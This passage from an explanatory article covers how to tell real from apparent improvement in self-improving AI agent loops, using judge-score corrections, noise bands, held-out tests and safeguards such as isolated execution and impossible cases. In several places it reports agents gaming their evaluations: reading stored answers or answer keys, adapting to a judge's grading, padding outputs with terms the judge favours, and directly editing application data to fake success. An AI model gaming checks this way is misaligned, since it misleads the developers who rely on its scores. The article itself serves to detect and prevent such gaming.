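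An agent can also get worse through training, even when it stores no lessons. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, used REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of GRPO, to train Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems, with a reward for each program that passed its tests. In one run, the pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps and then fell almost to zero by step 200. The type of problem and the reward did not change, and the tests, unlike a majority vote, could not start rewarding a wrong answer because it was popular.

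Lin attributes the fall to over-optimising a narrow set of patterns that earned rewards early in training. On this account, as the model used those patterns more often, its programs became less varied and it lost some of its broader programming ability. This is plausible, but Lin gives no measurements of variety during training to support it.

The size of the fall is also uncertain, because the pass rate at each step came from 16 attempts at one randomly chosen problem. Even if it never changed, a model that always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest would almost certainly score 100% at some point in 20 steps, and would have a three-in-four chance of scoring 0% at the last step.

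One of Lin's own tests shows that the pass rate at a single step can be misleading. Lin continued training for 20 steps from two saved versions of the model, one from near the peak and one from after the fall. The first run ended with a pass rate of 81% and the second with 0%, which Lin presents as a stark contrast, but the averages over the 20 steps were 27% and 24%.

Scores after training also differed between test sets. On one set of held-out Python problems, the untrained model scored 25.0%, and models trained with five rounds of REINFORCE averaged 12.3%. On another set, models trained the same way averaged 41.5%. A larger untrained model scored about the same on both sets (37.7% and 34.2%), so difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap.

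Lin also argues that a rising target score can hide losses elsewhere, such as less varied solutions and lower accuracy on hard problems, but the study has no data on either. It did test C++ problems, where the REINFORCE models scored 16% to 18%, but Lin did not report a score for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. It also tested prompts in languages other than English, where every model scored about zero, including the larger untrained one. The study therefore doesn't identify any ability that fell while the Python score rose.

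Lin tried several ways to prevent the decline. Penalising the model for moving away from a reference copy didn't work. In longer tests of ten training rounds, ordinary REINFORCE ended with an average pass rate of 11.8%. Stopping each round soon after its peak and continuing from the best version raised this to 22.2%, and GRPO without early stopping reached 20.7%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the early-stopping result comes from only three runs. Combining GRPO with early stopping helped in two of three runs, but in the third the pass rate fell from about 33% to zero in the last round.

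Early stopping depends on a score that falls when the model gets worse. Lin's software tests provided such a score, but the LLM judges in the rubric experiments did not.

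## How can real improvement be told from apparent improvement?

A developer can stop an improvement loop that is making the agent worse only if a trustworthy score shows the decline. When the score comes from an LLM judge, a five-point rise may mean that the agent improved, that the judge scores the new version more leniently, or that the new version did better by chance. To tell which, a developer needs some trusted labels and enough repeated runs.

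### Correcting a judge's score

The judge from the two-agent example passes 80% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones. If it passes 62.5% of an agent's 1,000 outputs, correcting for the two error rates as before gives a true share of good outputs of (0.625 − 0.30) / 0.50 = 65%.

The two error rates are themselves estimates from an anchor set, and any error in them carries over to the result. If θ is the corrected share and J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, then approximately

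variance of θ = [variance of pass rate + θ² × variance of TPR + (1 − θ)² × variance of FPR] / J².

With J = 0.5, the division doubles every standard error. The table shows what this does to the 65%.

| Labelled outputs in the anchor set | Outputs the judge scored | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates known exactly | 1,000 | 59% to 71% |
| 200 good, 200 bad | 1,000 | 55% to 75% |
| 50 good, 50 bad | 1,000 | 47% to 83% |
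| 50 good, 50 bad | 100,000 | 48% to 82% |

In the last row, the judge scores a hundred times as many outputs, but the interval hardly narrows because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the anchor set.

The judge's measured error rates also go out of date. Suppose the agent adopts a more confident style and the judge starts passing 40% of its bad outputs. If the agent's true quality stays at 65%, the pass rate rises to 66%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 72%, a false gain of seven points. Only new labels on the new version's outputs would reveal this, so the developer should measure the error rates again after any change that could affect the outputs' style or content.

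### Combining a few labels with many judge scores

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for getting more out of the same labels. Experts label a random sample of the current agent's outputs, and the judge scores both that sample and many more outputs. Then

estimate = judge's average on all the other outputs + average of (expert label − judge's verdict) on the sample.

Suppose the judge passes 62.5% of 1,000 outputs. On a separate sample of 200, experts accept 134 (67%) and the judge passes 128 (64%). The judge's pass rate on the sample is three points below the experts', so the estimated expert acceptance rate for the 1,000 outputs is 62.5% + 3% = 65.5%.

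Scoring a sample with both the judge and experts measures the judge's bias directly, so the estimate can be corrected however biased the judge is. A poor judge widens the confidence interval but does not shift the corrected estimate on average. The method requires a random sample and correct expert scores.

It doesn't always beat ignoring the judge. The table gives the half-width of the 95% interval, in percentage points, when 65% of outputs are good, experts label 200 outputs, and the judge scores 1,000 others.

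| Method | Judge passes 80% of good, 30% of bad | Judge passes 95% of good, 5% of bad |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Correction by error rates | 13.1 | 4.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| The same, with the best weight on the judge | 5.9 | 3.8 |

With the weaker judge, the basic method is slightly worse than the labels alone, because the judge adds more noise than information. The weighted version avoids this:

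estimate = experts' average + w × (judge's average on the other outputs − judge's average on the sample).

A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 means the judge isn't used. The developer can estimate the best weight from the labelled sample, and for the weaker judge it is about 0.4. With that weight, the 200 labels are about as useful as 250 labels without a judge, so a mediocre judge like this one saves experts very little time. With the more accurate judge, the 200 labels are as useful as about 590.

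The correction by error rates does badly in the first column because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores how many of the 200 outputs were good. It is still useful when the anchor set isn't a random sample of the agent's current work, for example when it contains equal numbers of good and bad letters. The developer then has to assume that the judge's error rates are the same on new outputs as on the anchor set.

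To compare two versions of an agent, experts can label outputs from both on the same tasks. The same formula then applies to the difference between the versions.

### Safeguards in a production loop

Better statistics would not have helped in the production failures described earlier, where agents read stored answers and a scoring program filled in missing grades. Wahi responded with PROCTOR, a system in which the judge's opinion is only one of several conditions for accepting a change.

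| Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|
| Isolated execution | The agent under test cannot reach files or stored results |
| Separated roles | One model diagnoses failures, another drafts a change to the instructions and a third audits the draft; only a coordinator can run tests or apply changes |
| Mechanical checks | A program rejects drafts that add too many examples or edits, tell the agent to read files or run commands, or break the output format |
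| Frozen held-out cases | The coordinator splits the cases once, hides the held-out ones from the other models and reads only their overall pass rate |
| Impossible cases | The suite includes a case that no honest agent can pass |

A draft that fails a mechanical check goes back for revision even if the auditor approves it. After three failed attempts, the coordinator restores the last good version.

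The first impossible case was an accident, a contract case whose answer key required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract would produce that answer, so a score of 100% meant that the agent had seen the key. Such cases can reveal cheating even when nobody knows how the agent cheats, but they could miss an agent that copied only some of the answers.

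Across about 50 iterations on ten test suites, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals. Six were changes that lowered the pass rate when the coordinator reran the tests. Three drafts told the agent to use tools it should not have, two added too many examples, one was the placeholder rubric, and one involved the impossible case. The total overstates what the automatic checks caught. By Wahi's account, a person noticed the placeholder, and the two drafts with too many examples broke a limit of one, although the model's instructions had allowed three.

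The auditor and the mechanical checks had approved all six of the changes that were later reversed, including one that cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. A model that reads a proposed change is evidently a poor guide to its effect, and the real safeguard is rerunning the tests. But when an LLM judge grades the rerun, a change that raises the judge's scores without improving the agent will also pass. For example, the explanations stuffed with terms the judge scored highly raised the measured pass rate, so they would have been kept after a rerun.

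Wahi also lists judge errors that no mechanical check addresses. In one case, an agent correctly identified an illegal 36-month contract term as the main violation, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon. The held-out sets were too small to help much with such errors. Most had four to eight cases, so one case moved the result by 12 to 25 points, and suites with fewer than 20 cases had no held-out set. Wahi doesn't report how much the loop improved the agents or compare results with and without the safeguards.

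On one suite of 100 cases, the models used about 15,000 tokens to diagnose, draft and audit a change, and about 45 million to run the tests. It therefore makes sense to start with the checks that use few tokens. Repeated runs, which the next decision depends on, account for most of the token use.

### How large a gain is large enough?

Wahi's loop keeps any change that does not lower the measured pass rate, so it keeps a useless edit unless chance lowers the score. Choosing the best-scoring of several edits makes this worse. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success on each of 50 tasks, and a developer tries ten edits that change nothing. The best of the ten will score about 71% on average with one run per task, and about 65% with five. Running that edit again and counting only the new runs removes the remaining bias, because those runs played no part in choosing it.

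The performance of an agent with a memory also depends on the order of its tasks. ReasoningBank's score fell by more than six points when Ye and colleagues shuffled the WebArena tasks. In a fair test, both versions of the agent run on the same set of random task orders, and each run starts from a copy of the memory that version would have in actual use.

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, built a search that measures this noise before it starts. Their system improves a harness around a fixed model, and it first runs the unchanged harness several times. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks that they ran twice each, two evaluations of the same harness could differ by three passes out of 178, or 1.7 points. They call this the noise band, and a proposed harness then has to meet these conditions:

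1. A model reads the changes to the code and finds no answers, names or other details that belong only to the practice tasks.
2. The score is no lower than the best score so far minus the noise band.
3. If the gain over the current harness exceeds the noise band, the extra cost is in proportion. On the coding tasks, the harness may use 10% more tokens, plus 25% for each additional pass.
4. If the gain is within the noise band, the change must justify itself in another way, mainly by using fewer tokens or adding a kind of component that the harness has never had.

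The best-scoring candidate that meets the conditions replaces the current harness. In the first coding round, the system kept a candidate that gained 3.9 points and rejected a similar one that gained 1.7 points but used 26% more tokens. A later candidate used 14% fewer tokens but failed the second condition because it scored 2.8 points lower.

That condition refers to the best score so far because small losses can add up. If each version only had to score within 1.7 points of the one before, the agent could lose 34 points over 20 rounds without any single drop being larger than noise.

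Xia and colleagues also ran the search with parts of these rules removed. They used 120 legal tasks for practice, and an LLM judge graded the attempts against detailed rubrics. They then tested each final harness on 40 more legal tasks and on three other benchmarks of professional work.

| Search | Practice tasks | Held-out legal tasks | Average on other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
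|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| No restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| No restrictions on acceptance | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| No restrictions on proposals | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| Full method | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The restrictions on proposals limit how many edits one candidate may combine, and this limit falls from three at the start to one at the end. The restrictions also direct the search away from ideas that have already failed.

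The search with the highest practice score gained only 0.6 points on the other benchmarks, while the full method gained 3.9. The held-out legal tasks would not have revealed this difference, because every evolved harness scored about 89 on them. These tasks shared a judge and a rubric style with the practice tasks, so a harness that had adapted to the grading did well on both. A rival method, Meta-Harness, scored 93.0 on the practice tasks and 40.6 elsewhere. Its final harness included a 730-word working method that largely restated how the practice tasks were graded. Held-out tasks can reveal that an agent has memorised particular cases, but a developer needs a different grader to check whether the agent has adapted to the usual one.

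The main result held up when the researchers repeated the search from the start, with an average score of 43.7 on the other benchmarks. This repeat is better evidence than the published confidence intervals, which are oddly lopsided, with most estimates near the lower end. LLM judges graded the other benchmarks too, but the method also improved scores on engineering problems that simulators graded, from 17.7 to 22.0 on a benchmark the search had not used.

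### Protecting what already works

An average gain can hide new failures. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, use a rule that limits these losses directly. Their system keeps an archive of harnesses and compares each new one with its parent, task by task. If Δ is the change in success rate on a task, the new harness needs

sum of all Δ > 0, and sum of the losses ≤ a fixed tolerance.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.5 and each task is attempted three times. One edit raises a task from zero successes to three and lowers another from three to two. Its net gain is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 and its losses are 0.33, so it qualifies. A second edit raises two tasks from zero successes to three and lowers one from three to zero. Its net gain is larger, at 1.0, but its losses are also 1.0, so it doesn't qualify.

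With few runs, some of these apparent losses and gains are due to luck. DarwinX therefore screens harnesses with three attempts per task and adds promising ones to the archive. Before using a harness as the basis for further search, it confirms the harness with five attempts and retests the tasks that earlier versions could solve. Rejected harnesses stay in the archive because one may contain an edit that works well with another edit.

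The measured gain depended heavily on which tasks were used for testing. On TerminalWorld, another set of command-line tasks, the score on the practice subset rose from 50.5% to 100%. On 41 held-out tasks, the evolved harness scored 68.3% and the original 61.0%, a difference of three tasks that could easily be due to luck.

The browser experiment is more relevant to tasks without a checker, because an LLM judge supplied the feedback. The system practised on 300 invented tasks, kept 26 changes and reversed 36. Zhang and colleagues then tested the revised system on 1,260 tasks from WebArena-Infinity, where programs check the outcome. Although the system had learned only from the judge, its success rate rose from 43.5% to 93.0%.

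The original harness came from a coding agent, so some of that gain was catching up with an existing browser harness, which scored 86.1% with the same model. The practice tasks also came from the same ten applications as the test, though not from its task list.

The researchers also audited how the agents had succeeded, and counted a success as a failure if the agent had cheated, for example by changing the application's stored data directly. The original harness had 120 such successes and the evolved one had 17. Without the audit, the original would have scored 53.0%, so the reported gain would have been smaller. Auditing methods can therefore increase or reduce a measured gain, and it is worth doing for both the old and new versions.

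### Rollback and removal

Deciding which parts of a harness to remove is harder than restoring a saved earlier version. RRSI marks a component for deletion if no change to it has raised the score in the last four or five rounds. But a component can fail to raise the score either because the model no longer needs it or because the tasks are too hard with or without it.

In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this matters for skills by generating a task for each of more than 1,000 public skills and running a model with and without the skill. One published rule retires a skill when the two scores differ by less than ten points. It removed 57.5% of the skills in cases where the model failed either way. On a separate benchmark, 28 of the rule's 31 retirements were based on tasks that no run fully passed. Running the same task more often does not help, because the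 score difference is still zero when the model fails both with and without the skill.

Wang and colleagues propose retiring a skill only if the model scores at least 80% without it and some other model does better with the skill on that task. Without the second condition, the high score may only mean that the task was easy. A limitation of the study is that the judge was the same model as the main one under test. But whichever judge is used, a test that every version fails can't show that a component is useless.

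### Which iteration counts?

Researchers often report the best result from a series of attempts. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had models answer each question repeatedly, while showing them all their earlier attempts and some form of feedback. Their tables give the highest accuracy that a model reached in 20 iterations.

Identifying the best iteration requires the correct answers. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet used its own feedback, it did best in iteration 6 on a set of competition mathematics problems, iteration 17 on programming problems and iteration 9 on Olympiad problems. Someone using the method on new questions would not know when to stop.

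The best score of 20 rounds also partly reflects luck. If a model had a 60% chance on each of 30 problems and never improved, its best score in 20 independent rounds would average about 76%. The rounds in this study were not independent, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but one of the study's experiments suggests that feedback does not explain all of the improvement. On 30 competition problems, GPT-5 mini peaked at 93.3% with its own feedback, and still peaked at 91.7% when told after every attempt that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The same change lowered o4-mini's peak more, from 91.1% to 83.3%.

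The comparison between feedback and no feedback is fairer, since both were scored on their best iteration. Averaged over six benchmarks, self-feedback reached about 71% and repeated attempts without feedback about 67%. Even so, choosing the best iteration favors a method whose results vary more from round to round.

Tu and colleagues also tried choosing the most common answer among a model's attempts so far, which needs no answer key. With self-feedback on the competition problems, this lowered GPT-5 mini's result from 93.3% to 91.1%, and on graduate-level science questions it raised the result from 79.9% to 80.4%. Choosing without an answer key may therefore lose little accuracy. But the table still reports the best performance over 20 iterations, so the correct answers may have determined how many attempts were included in the vote.

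A researcher can avoid the problem by deciding in advance which iteration to score, or by letting the system select one using only the information it would have when deployed and scoring that selection. The same applies to choosing a training checkpoint.

### What tests of label-free methods establish

Most methods proposed for use without labels have been tested on tasks that have graders. RHO's best result came from software tasks with tests, and majority-vote training has mostly been applied to mathematics. Researchers have little choice, because they need a grader to find out whether the method worked.

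Such tests show that the loop can run without labels and that the improvement on those tasks was real, but not that the loop would also work on the tenant's letter. Tasks with graders usually have definite answers, and many return error messages that help the agent even without a grade. Researchers also see the graded results while they develop a method, so the labels can influence which prompts and settings they keep. Simonds and colleagues, for example, needed a real checker to tell which of their judge prompts worked.

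Success on one kind of graded task doesn't guarantee success on another. In the study by Tu and colleagues, self-feedback helped on average in mathematics and programming, but it lowered most models' scores on research questions that needed outside information, which a model can't supply by criticising itself.

A stricter test would hide the grader from the researchers until they had finalized every prompt, setting and stopping rule. For work without a grader, the nearest equivalent is a blind comparison by experts.

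### A procedure for the oversubscribed scheduler

The repair firm with more requests than it can handle needs several of these methods at once, because programs can check only part of what makes a schedule good. A reasonable procedure is as follows.

1. Collect requests from past days and divide the days into practice days, comparison days and sealed days. Add one day on which the requests provably can't all fit. If the agent's schedule for that day passes as serving everyone, the checker is faulty or the agent has found a way round it.
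2. Check every schedule against the original requests with a program that the agent cannot edit. An infeasible schedule earns nothing, however valuable it looks.
3. Divide the value of each feasible schedule by that day's upper bound. A result above 100% means that the bound, the score or the feasibility check is wrong.
4. Run the current version twice on each comparison day to measure the noise. If two runs on the same day typically differ by four percentage points (one standard deviation), the average difference over 40 days has a standard error of about 0.6.
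5. Keep a change only if it raises the average by at least two standard errors, here 1.3 points, without large losses on any type of job. Otherwise restore the previous version.
6. After every few accepted changes, show dispatchers pairs of schedules for the same day, one from the new version and one from the last version they approved. Hide which is which and randomise the order.
7. Stop when three rounds in a row produce no acceptable change, or when the remaining gap to the bound is worth less than another round would cost.

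The dispatchers are there to catch requirements that the score leaves out, such as not giving one technician every distant job. With 50 pairs and no ties, one version must win at least 33 for the difference to be statistically significant. A version that dispatchers prefer 70% of the time would reach that threshold nearly four times in five. If the dispatchers prefer the old version even though the new one scores higher, the firm should ask them why, add the missing requirement to the checker or the score, and go back to the old version.

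If the agent stays well below the bound, for example at 87%, running an exact solver for a long time on a few typical days may be more useful than another round of edits, because it could show whether the gap comes from the agent or from a loose bound.

The comparison days gradually become a less reliable test because the loop keeps choosing versions that do well on them. Even with the two-standard-error rule, there is a 37% chance that at least one of 20 useless edits passes. The firm should run the original and final versions once on the sealed days and report the difference between their results as the improvement.
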